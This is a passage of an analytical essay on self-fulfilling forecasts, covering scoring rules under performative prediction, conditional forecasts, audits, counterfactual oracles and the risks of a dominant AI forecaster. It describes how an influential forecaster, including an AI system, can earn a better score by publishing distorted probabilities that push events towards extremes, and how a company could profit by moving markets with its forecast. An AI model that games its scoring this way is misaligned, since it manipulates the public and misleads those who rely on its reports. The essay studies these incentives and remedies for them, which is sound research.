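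If the staff leaned towards the target, their forecasts would be too low when underlying inflation was above target and too high when it was below. A bias that changes direction is consistent with this, but none of this evidence shows that they leaned. The bias is also consistent with a run of ordinary surprises, or with the economist Carlos Capistrán's view that the Fed's dislike of each kind of error changed over time. A direct test would have to compare the errors with the target, but the Fed had no official 2% target until January 2012, near the end of the data. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu claim only that feedback could have contributed.

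### Two examples with strong influence

The central bank's staff influence inflation through a committee, but the problem is worse when the public responds directly to a forecast and moves the outcome towards it. Suppose the baseline probability of a recession is 40% and the forecaster's influence, α in the response map, is 0.8.

A forecaster who badly misreads the economy publishes a 90% chance of recession when the baseline is 40%. The forecast itself raises the probability by 40 points, to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. The forecast was 50 points from the baseline, but the visible miss is only 10 points. Even that would be hard to notice, because it appears only as recessions in about 80 of every 100 such cases instead of 90. Since people lose trust in a forecaster mainly after visible misses, this one would lose very little.

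Knowing about the influence doesn't solve the problem if the forecaster is aiming for a good score. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a recession as 1 and no recession as 0. Lower scores are better, and the rule is "proper", which means it rewards honest probabilities as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. The table shows what happens when the forecast does affect the event.

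| Forecast | Resulting probability | Visible miss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 8 points | 0.08 |
| 20% | 24% | 4 points | 0.18 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 points | 0.24 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.17 |
| 100% | 88% | 12 points | 0.12 |

The self-consistent forecast of 40% has the highest loss in the table. A forecast of 0% lowers the probability to 8% and has a third of the loss. Even the badly mistaken forecast of 90% has a lower loss than the accurate one.

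This happens because the expected Brier loss has two parts: the squared gap between the forecast and the resulting probability, r, and the unpredictability of the event, r(1 − r), which is largest at 50%. Forecasters normally can't change the second part, but an influential one can reduce it by pushing the probability towards 0% or 100%. Moving the forecast from 40% to 39% lowers the probability of a recession to 39.2%. The 0.2-point gap adds only 0.000004 to the loss, while the lower unpredictability reduces it by about 0.0017, some four hundred times as much.

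In this case the dishonest forecast happens to help people, because it makes a recession less likely. But if the baseline probability were 60%, the forecaster would score best by predicting a recession with certainty, which would raise the probability to 92%.

### The limits of scoring rules

Changing the scoring rule does not guarantee honest forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every rule that normally makes honesty the single best policy can fail when forecasts influence events. For any such rule, there are response maps with exactly one self-consistent forecast where a different forecast earns a better expected score. For a randomly chosen smooth response map, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it puts a probability of 0 or 1 on some outcome.

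The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence. With a baseline of 40% and an influence of 0.2, the best forecast under the Brier score is about 37%, and the resulting probability is about 39%. With an influence of 0.4, the best forecast falls to 20% and the resulting probability to 32%. Oesterheld and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability under the Brier score. For an event with two outcomes, the limit is half the influence, or 20 points in the second case.

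For events with two outcomes, they also find rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the public responds. These rules are impractical because the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. In their example, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents for accuracy near one-half. They prove that any rule this accurate must have the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence, even when that influence is small.

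Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response maps and the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. A forecast would be off by roughly that much if it were seven percentage points too high for one outcome, seven too low for another and right for the rest. Real audiences don't respond at random, so we can't infer much from the simulation about how large the errors would be in practice.

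Even a scoring rule that produced self-consistent forecasts would favour some of them over others. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60%.

### Seeking a good score and reporting beliefs

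All of this assumes a forecaster who knows how the public will respond and chooses the forecast that will score best. A forecaster can also take the response as given and report what it now believes. Suppose it publishes 90% for many similar events, finds that 80% of them happen, and publishes 80% for the next group. With an influence of 0.8, its later forecasts are 72%, 66% and so on. After ten revisions it publishes about 45%, close to the self-consistent 40%.

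Oesterheld and colleagues show that several standard ways of training a machine-learning model work like this, because each update compares the forecast with outcomes that have already happened. They find something similar in prediction markets where each trader can barely move the price. Such traders can't gain much by manipulating the event, so the market price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast.

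Reporting beliefs removes the reason to manipulate people, but the forecasts can still harm them. In the earlier example of the depositors, forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all self-consistent. A forecaster that starts at 40% sees fewer failures than it predicted, revises its forecast downwards and eventually approaches 0%. One that starts at 60% approaches 100% and helps to ruin the banks, even though it has no motive to do so.

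A forecaster who seeks a good score would be hard to tell from an honest but overconfident one by their records. Both tend to publish extreme probabilities, and the outcomes are slightly less extreme.

Central banks care more about inflation than about their forecasting scores, so neither description fits them well. A bank that forecasts 2% inflation may be reporting what it believes, or it may hope that firms will set their prices accordingly.

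### Conditional forecasts

If a forecast changes events because somebody acts on it, the forecaster can predict what would follow from each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

They use an epidemic as an example. Officials impose social distancing if the published probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents a large outbreak. As in the earlier example of a bank rescue, no single probability can be right. But a forecast that the outbreak will be large without distancing and small with it is correct whatever the officials do.

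This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision on distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables affect which, we can guarantee a correct conditional forecast only when its conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

A central bank that forecasts inflation separately for policy rates of 3%, 4% and 5% accounts for the forecast's effect on its own committee's rate decision, but not for its effect on firms' prices. A furniture maker who reads that inflation will be 4% if the rate stays at 3% may still raise her prices. On the commitment view this hardly matters, because people respond to the rate rather than to the forecast. On the information and coordination views it can matter a great deal, so the bank would also have to state what it assumes firms expect. Each added condition makes the forecast harder to use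 and test, because the exact combination may never occur.

Even a well-posed conditional forecast is hard to score, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work, restated here as a choice between two plans. A government adopts the plan with the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A has a 50% chance and plan B has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the government chooses A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the government chooses B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The forecast for B was accurate, and the false forecast for A is never tested.

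Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and they offer two solutions. One is for the government to pay the forecaster mainly according to whether the chosen plan succeeds, with a small bonus for accuracy. The forecaster then earns more by being honest about A, because A succeeds twice as often. The bonus must not outweigh the difference between the plans, so the government has to know roughly how large that difference is. It also has to define success, which for a central bank means deciding how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. Paying for success also means that the forecaster is no longer neutral about the result.

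Their other solution is to subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the event was, so the score reflects only the miss. In the recession example, a forecast of 40% would then lose nothing, and a forecast of 0% would lose 0.0064, the square of its 8-point miss. The judge needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions to make the estimate, and many more to make it precise. A lender with thousands of similar loans could do this, but a country has only one inflation rate each year. The method also wouldn't expose the forecaster who published 90%, who would lose only 0.01, because it compares the forecast with the probability of a recession after the forecast has influenced it.

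An older method is to choose between plans partly at random. If the government picked plan B at random 5% of the time and plan A otherwise, it could count the score for the forecast about B twenty times as heavily whenever it chose B. The forecaster would then expect a lower score if it misreported either forecast. A central bank using this method would occasionally have to set an interest rate that it thought was wrong.

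Boeken and colleagues also mention making several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. A forecaster that makes an event easier to predict then helps its rivals as much as itself. This works only if the rivals know about as much as it does and don't cooperate with it.

### Audits and forecasts kept secret

A judge could investigate how the forecaster arrived at its number instead of waiting for the outcome. Chan adds such audits to the model of influence used here. Suppose the chance of being caught is the square of the misreport, so publishing 20% instead of 40% carries a 4% risk. Suppose also that the fine equals the largest possible Brier loss. With an influence of 0.8, audits raise the best forecast from 0% to 20%. If the fine is five times as large, the best forecast is about 38%.

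Every proper scoring rule leaves some distortion, except in special cases such as a baseline of 50%. Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and fining it for misreporting, instead of scoring it on the outcome. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, but the auditor needs some idea of the baseline probability, which the forecaster was supposed to supply. Chan also notes that it isn't clear how to fine an algorithm. Auditors of a central bank could at least compare the published forecast with the staff's working papers.

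Another option is to test the forecaster on sealed predictions that nobody reads until the event is over, so they can't cause or prevent it. The test needs many predictions, because one success may be luck. It also needs a complete record of them, or the forecaster could seal several different predictions and reveal only the best.

Stuart Armstrong proposed building this test into an AI system that answers questions, a design known as a counterfactual oracle. A random draw decides whether anyone will see the system's answer. If nobody will, the answer is scored against what happens. If people will see it, the system receives a fixed reward. Its answer therefore affects its score only when it can't affect the world. In the recession example, the honest forecast of 40% has an expected loss of 0.24 when unread, compared with 0.40 for an unread forecast of 0%.

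The drawback is that the system predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the earlier example, a government will rescue a struggling bank if the published probability of failure reaches 50%. The oracle would answer 70%, the chance of failure without a rescue. Publishing that forecast triggers the rescue and lowers the chance to 10%. The warning is useful, but anyone who looks only at published forecasts will think the oracle is usually wrong. A forecaster that depends on public trust might start to soften such warnings, and only the record of unread forecasts would show that the warnings were justified.

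That record would grow slowly. If one in twenty quarterly forecasts stayed secret, a single test would take five years on average. The public would go without a forecast in those quarters and might take the silence as a sign of trouble. The forecast would also have to be withheld from everyone who could act on it. Even the Greenbook doesn't meet that condition, because the FOMC reads it before every meeting. Sealing it would mean that the committee had to set interest rates without its own staff's advice.

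Publishing the forecast in only some regions would be a less costly test. But firms in regions without the forecast may sell to customers in regions with it, so the two groups would not stay separate for long.

### Published scenarios

Central banks have mostly chosen a less formal remedy, the scenario, which describes one way the economy might develop, such as a lasting rise in oil prices, and what would follow. After the Bank of England's poor forecasts in the early 2020s, its governing body asked Ben Bernanke in July 2023 to review its methods. The Bank's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) presents his 12 recommendations, and Bernanke's later paper notes that the review called for more use of alternative scenarios. Capital Economics' *UK Bernanke Review of BoE Forecasting (Apr. 2024)* (2024) welcomed the proposed changes but called it a shame that he did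 not recommend publishing projections for interest rates.

In May 2025 Bernanke proposed something similar for the Federal Reserve. Once a quarter, along with the policy decision, the Fed would publish a review containing a full economic forecast and, when useful, alternative scenarios. The staff would be responsible for the forecast, as they are at the European Central Bank, and the FOMC would not have to approve it. The committee tried to agree on a process for a joint forecast in 2012 but failed, largely because its 19 participants work in different cities and have only two days together at each meeting. Bernanke thinks a consistent forecast with stated assumptions is necessary because the medians in the dot plot don't form a coherent forecast that the staff could vary to produce scenarios.

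He uses 2021 to show how scenarios could have helped. The Fed might have explained why it expected the rise in inflation to be temporary and how it would respond if inflation turned out higher and lasted longer. In its statements that year, the Fed said it was prepared to adjust policy if risks emerged, but it repeated the same words each time without giving details. With a fuller explanation, investors would have known more about the Fed's policy rule before they needed it, and a wrong central forecast might have damaged the Fed's credibility less.

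In *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compare Bernanke's plan with two alternatives. One is the linked projections they favour on their blog, Money and Banking. The other is a proposal by Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy for the committee itself to publish illustrative responses to several scenarios. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think a combination could work better than any one of the three, since all would reveal more about how the Fed responds to the economy.

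The drawback of guidance based on scenarios is a less definite message. Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects responses from economists who follow the Bank of England. One of them, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price, warned that such guidance might raise British risk premiums, the extra return that investors demand for uncertainty. Publishing three paths instead of one also gives people less to coordinate their expectations on. They may still settle on a single path, which may not be the one the bank thinks most likely.

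Scenarios are also harder to score than ordinary forecasts. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios based on different assumptions about US tariffs, and no main forecast. If tariffs followed neither path, the outcome could not show that either scenario was wrong. Attaching probabilities would make scenarios easier to score, but it would also give the forecaster an incentive again to push events towards the scenario it had rated more likely. Observers could still check whether the bank did what it had said it would, such as raising its rate if inflation persisted as in one of the scenarios.

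## What would carry over to a dominant AI forecaster

A central bank helps to steer the economy it forecasts. An AI company that publishes the chance of a recession does not set interest rates, so people would need some other reason to act on its forecasts. The most obvious reason is that its past forecasts have been accurate.

### The record in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on elections, wars and similar events. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In July, forecasters on the site had given an AI a 15% chance of winning, according to Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog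 Astral Codex Ten. With about fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring cup but was 40th partway through the summer one.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

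The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answers 50% would score 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

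Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions two years earlier and that the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams.

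These objections to ForecastBench are fair, and the institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. They are much weaker against the Metaculus comparison, where both sides answered the same questions. Good Judgment replies that Metaculus's professionals are not its superforecasters. It also wrote in July that those professionals were still winning by a large margin, although this had stopped being true in the spring.

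No single system dominates. Preseen, Cassi, Mantic, FutureSearch and others compete, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. But competing systems can still give much the same forecast. When Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, they answered 7% and 8.8%. Competitors can also underestimate the same development. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI has since solved one.

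All these contests measure accuracy, not influence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for AI forecasting, but the familiar examples concern individuals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on predictions that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates the applicant as risky, and the extra cost helps cause a default.

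It would be much harder to show that an AI forecast had helped to cause a recession. Researchers would have to separate the forecast's effect from the effect of the news it was based on, which is the problem Bauer and Swanson raised about the Fed. They would also have few recessions to compare, whereas a bank can compare thousands of loans.

### How an AI forecaster differs from a central bank

An AI company can't commit to making a recession happen, so on the commitment view its forecasts have no influence unless someone who controls the outcome decides to follow them.

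A dominant AI's forecasts of company earnings could become targets, as Wall Street analysts' forecasts already are for managers. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared analysts' estimates with those of the AI company Samaya, and Samaya's won 40 times out of 50. If investors began to judge companies against the AI's estimate, managers would have a reason to aim for it, and they have some control over whether they hit it.

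The AI has an advantage over the Fed in how much people think it knows. Professional forecasters have had little to learn about the economy from the Fed in recent decades, but the ForecastBench scores suggest that ordinary people could learn a good deal from the best AI systems. Even investors might learn from them. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* describes a machine-learning model that avoided predictable mistakes investors made between 2005 and 2023, using only information available to them at the time. So an AI could have an information effect without secret data if it interpreted public data better than others did, which is the advantage Romer and Romer thought the Fed's staff had.

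It is harder for an AI than for the Fed to create a shared audience. Traders all read a Fed announcement at once, and each knows the others are reading it. A business owner who asks an AI about next year's economy usually does so alone and may not know whether her customers have asked the same question. An AI could therefore reach many more people than the Fed does but coordinate them less.

An AI's accuracy is easier to check than a central bank's. The FOMC publishes projections four times a year, while Metaculus' *FutureEval* and ForecastBench score AI systems on large numbers of questions as the results come in. But a public score can mislead. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench, found that the superforecasters' score on one type of question fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not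 changed. The benchmark rescales its scores as its pool of questions changes. Companies also replace their systems frequently, so a good record may belong to a system that nobody uses now. And success on hundreds of short-term questions is only indirect evidence of how well a system forecasts recessions.

The last difference is that a central bank has a public mandate. If the Fed forecast a 60% chance of recession, Congress would ask how it was responding, and the Fed could cut its interest rate. People who expected the cut would have less reason to reduce their own spending. An AI company could publish the same forecast without owing anyone a response. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control.

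### A 60% recession forecast in three settings

In a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* survey, economists put the chance of a US recession over the next year at 25%, down from 33% (Econbrowser, *GDP's Trajectory*, 2026). Suppose the evidence supports 25%, but an AI system that most people trust gives 60%. The four views differ on how much this error would matter and in which setting it would matter most.

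| View | Public headline | Same answer given privately to millions | Advice to a government or large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Large effect if the recipient usually follows the advice |
| Information | Large effect on readers who know less than the AI | Same effect on each person who asks | Depends on how much the recipient learns |
| Coordination | Largest effect | Smaller effect, unless users know that others got the same answer | Little extra effect unless the advice leaks |
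| Limited influence | Small, brief effect | Larger effect than a headline, because users asked | Lasts only while the advice seems accurate |

We can put rough numbers on the coordination view by treating the chance of a recession as the figure a firm plans around. Suppose the furniture maker's order book suggests a 25% chance, and she trusts the AI and her order book equally. She also cares a great deal about matching other firms, so we set r to 0.8 in Morris and Shin's model. Their model assumes that every firm has the public forecast. If only some firms have it, the model implies that we should multiply r by the share of other firms that do.

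| Other firms she thinks have the forecast | Weight on the forecast | Chance of recession she plans for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 42.5% |
| Half | 0.63 | 46.9% |
| All | 0.83 | 54.2% |

On the information view alone, she would plan for 42.5% in every case. The rest of the effect comes from what she thinks others have seen. Private answers could therefore gradually have the same effect as a public headline, as people realise that everyone consults the same system.

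Private answers can do harm even before that happens. If the AI gives a million firms the same mistaken 60%, their average plan will be 17.5 points too gloomy, even if each firm thinks it was the only one to ask. An official who surveyed these firms might mistake their agreement for independent evidence of a coming recession. When the forecast is a public headline, officials can at least see where the number came from and dispute it.

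The limited-influence view gives a different reason to take private answers seriously. The Americans in the 2018 experiment soon forgot what they had read about inflation, but forgetting matters less if people get a forecast just before a decision. Someone who asks an AI whether to buy a car, and hears that a recession is likely, may decide that afternoon, whereas she might have forgotten a headline from the spring or never seen it.

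The coordination view predicts a larger effect from the headline than from private answers, and the limited-influence view predicts the opposite. An AI company could test the coordination view by telling a random half of its users that everyone receives the same forecast. If coordination matters, those users should change their plans more than the others.

People may also reject a forecast they asked for. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that he asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The movement he belongs to was spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. He was troubled but didn't give up hope, because he thought the question was unlike the ones AI forecasters had proved themselves on. If the movement's donors had believed the forecasts and stopped giving, a treaty would presumably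 have become even less likely.

Advice can push the outcome either way, depending on who gets it. A government that believes the 60% forecast may cut taxes, which makes a recession less likely, while a large bank that believes it may stop lending, which makes one more likely. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same contrast in hospitals. Staff may arrange extra care that prevents a predicted readmission, but if a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw the treatment that could have saved them.

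If the government's tax cut works, it also makes the forecast look wrong. On the limited-influence view, ministers might then stop listening to an adviser who had been right. Separate forecasts with and without the tax cut would avoid this problem, but they are harder to make. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026.

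Even with an accurate conditional forecast, the government may not know what effect a policy would have. Governments often cut taxes when the economy is already weak, so recessions may be more common after tax cuts even if tax cuts help to prevent them. The institute is studying this problem with a strategy game. In the game, unlike in a real economy, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

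### AI forecasts of the policy rate

Central banks may have to respond to AI forecasts of their own decisions. Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, examine how the wide availability of AI could affect what people expect from monetary policy. They present a conceptual model of self-fulfilling economic prophecies driven by AI and discuss eight strategies central banks could adopt in response. They think central banks may find it hard to adapt and should make it a priority. A conceptual model can show how such a prophecy might arise, but researchers would need data to estimate its strength.

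A central bank sets its own policy rate, which limits how far an AI forecast of that rate can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a popular AI predicts that the Fed will cut its rate from 4% to 3%, and investors believe it. Bond yields fall, people borrow and spend more, and inflation rises. If the Fed follows its usual policy rule, it now has less reason to cut, so the forecast tends to be self-defeating. It comes true only if the Fed cuts anyway, perhaps because officials don't want to disappoint investors.

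The Fed could also go along with the forecast by mistake. Officials might see the lower yields as evidence that the natural rate had fallen, as in the hall-of-mirrors model. AI systems could make this mistake more likely because they also use market prices. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past Fed decisions and found that it did about as well as the market. In explaining one forecast, the system reported relying heavily on trackers of market prices, so investors who consult such a system are partly seeing their own expectations.

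A central bank that gives less guidance may leave more room for an outside forecaster. A widely trusted AI could fill the role that Claudia Sahm gave John Williams in 2026, but unlike Williams, it would have no vote on the policy rate.

### One forecast drawn from competing AIs

Alexander expects AI forecasters to disagree at times, because of biased companies, government pressure or differences in training data. In Astral Codex Ten he argues that prediction markets, where people bet on events, could still supply one "canonical" forecast. Suppose one AI puts the chance of a recession at 20% and another at 60%. If a contract that pays $1 in a recession costs 40 cents, the first AI will bet against a recession and the second will bet on one. Over many such bets, the better forecaster wins money from the worse one and so has more to bet. The price therefore comes to reflect the forecasts of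 the more accurate AIs, and nobody has to decide in advance which ones to trust. Alexander also expects cheap AI labour to make this possible for many more questions, with hundreds of AI agents betting on each.

The coordination view supports part of this argument. The furniture maker may not know which AI her suppliers use, but she might reasonably assume they have seen the market price. Competition between AI companies therefore wouldn't prevent people from sharing one forecast. If Alexander is right, the dominant forecaster could be a market, even if no single AI dominates.

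But people would also give a canonical price extra weight because others were watching it, so its errors would matter more. Betting corrects an error only if some traders don't share it. When nearly everyone underestimates the same thing, as forecasters did with progress in mathematics, few traders bet against the mistake. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

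Adding more AIs may not help. In the comparison that Wilson reports, the ten best AI systems nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems was 12 points behind. A market should do better than that large team because the most successful systems have more money to bet, but only after there have been enough bets to show which systems are good.

A market also needs traders who have done their own research. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. Cassi's system beat that 70.9 by 5.7 points, so the best AI forecasters probably do add information beyond the market price.

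An AI that only copies the price has no reason to bet, so it doesn't distort the market. It can still mislead people about how much evidence there is. If the furniture maker checks a price of 60% against three AIs that all rely on it, she will see roughly the same number four times and may think she has four independent estimates.

The price would also reflect how traders expect the government to respond. A recession contract might cost only 25 cents because traders are confident that the Fed will cut its rate. If the Fed concluded from the low price that no cut was necessary, it would make the mistake that Bernanke and Woodford warned about in relying on private inflation forecasts.

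### Which central bank practices could transfer

The FOMC gives its scheduled announcements to everyone at the same time, which let researchers measure how its words moved prices in half-hour windows. An AI company could publish a recession forecast on fixed dates, so that outsiders could measure its influence in the same way and no customer could trade on it first. But AI companies answer questions on demand. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to answer Alexander's question about colds, at a cost of $8. To keep a recession forecast secret until its release date, a company would have to make its system refuse questions about a recession until then, along with related questions about unemployment or car sales. After a simultaneous release, all readers would also know that others had the same number, so on the coordination view any error would have more influence.

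When a central bank states the policy rate that its inflation forecast assumes, outsiders can more easily tell whether a miss came from poor forecasting or a change in policy. An AI company could also state what its recession forecast assumes about interest rates and oil prices. The Australian experience suggests that many readers would forget these assumptions and remember only the headline probability, such as a 60% chance of recession.

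Private users can at least ask follow-up questions. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An AI can explore far more possibilities than a team of people could. Ten yes-or-no assumptions produce 1,024 combinations, and Alexander thinks an AI could forecast all of them for slightly more money.

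However, an AI's assumptions would be less reliable than a central bank's, because a central bank can state the rate path it intends to follow, while an AI has to predict it. A widely trusted AI also has to make assumptions about how people will react to its forecast. Its explanations may not show how it reached that forecast. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at producing plausible justifications for what they say.

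The dot plot shows disagreement among FOMC participants, although readers who look only at the median miss it. An AI company could similarly publish the range of answers from repeated runs of its system. But FOMC participants are different people who can interpret the same data differently. Repeated runs of one model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake, and a narrow range would then give false reassurance.

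Forecasts from competing companies are a better source of disagreement. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the AI systems' reasoning. Readers can see where the forecasts differ and why. This would be harder to arrange if one company dominated and had no interest in appearing next to its competitors. Publishing competing forecasts together could weaken the dominant forecast's influence, since laboratory participants trusted a central bank's projection less when it came with a range. That would be a benefit if the main worry is that people trust the AI too much.

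The Reserve Bank of Australia published a review of its failed guidance, and Romer and Romer used the Fed's old Greenbooks to test the staff's forecasts. An AI company could save every version of a forecast along with the evidence its system used, and publish a review after each large miss.

A five-year publication delay like the Greenbook's would be far too long for AI, because the company would have replaced the system several times by then. Private answers would be hard to review, because the company would have to publish what it had told millions of users without revealing who they were. A review could also miss errors if the forecast had changed the outcome in a way that hid them.

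Central banks partly separate the people who make forecasts from those who use them, and Bernanke's proposal for the Fed would go further. The Australian board was reluctant to describe the uncertainty in its guidance, which suggests why separation might help. But in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, even forecasters who care only about accuracy have a reason to shade their numbers, so separation has limits.

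An AI company's incentives may be harder to separate, because it can profit directly from the outcome. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and FutureSearch reported beating the stock market by 25%. Such profits are good evidence of skill, and they give a company a reason to be accurate as long as its forecasts don't affect the price or the event.

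A dominant forecaster could profit without being accurate. Suppose recession contracts cost 25 cents, and the company buys a million for $250,000. It then publishes its forecast of a 60% chance of recession, the price rises to 40 cents, and the company sells its contracts for $400,000. It makes $150,000 whether or not a recession follows, and whether or not it believed the forecast. The company could stop trading and sell subscriptions instead, but its best-paying subscribers would probably be traders, who would want the forecast before everyone else.
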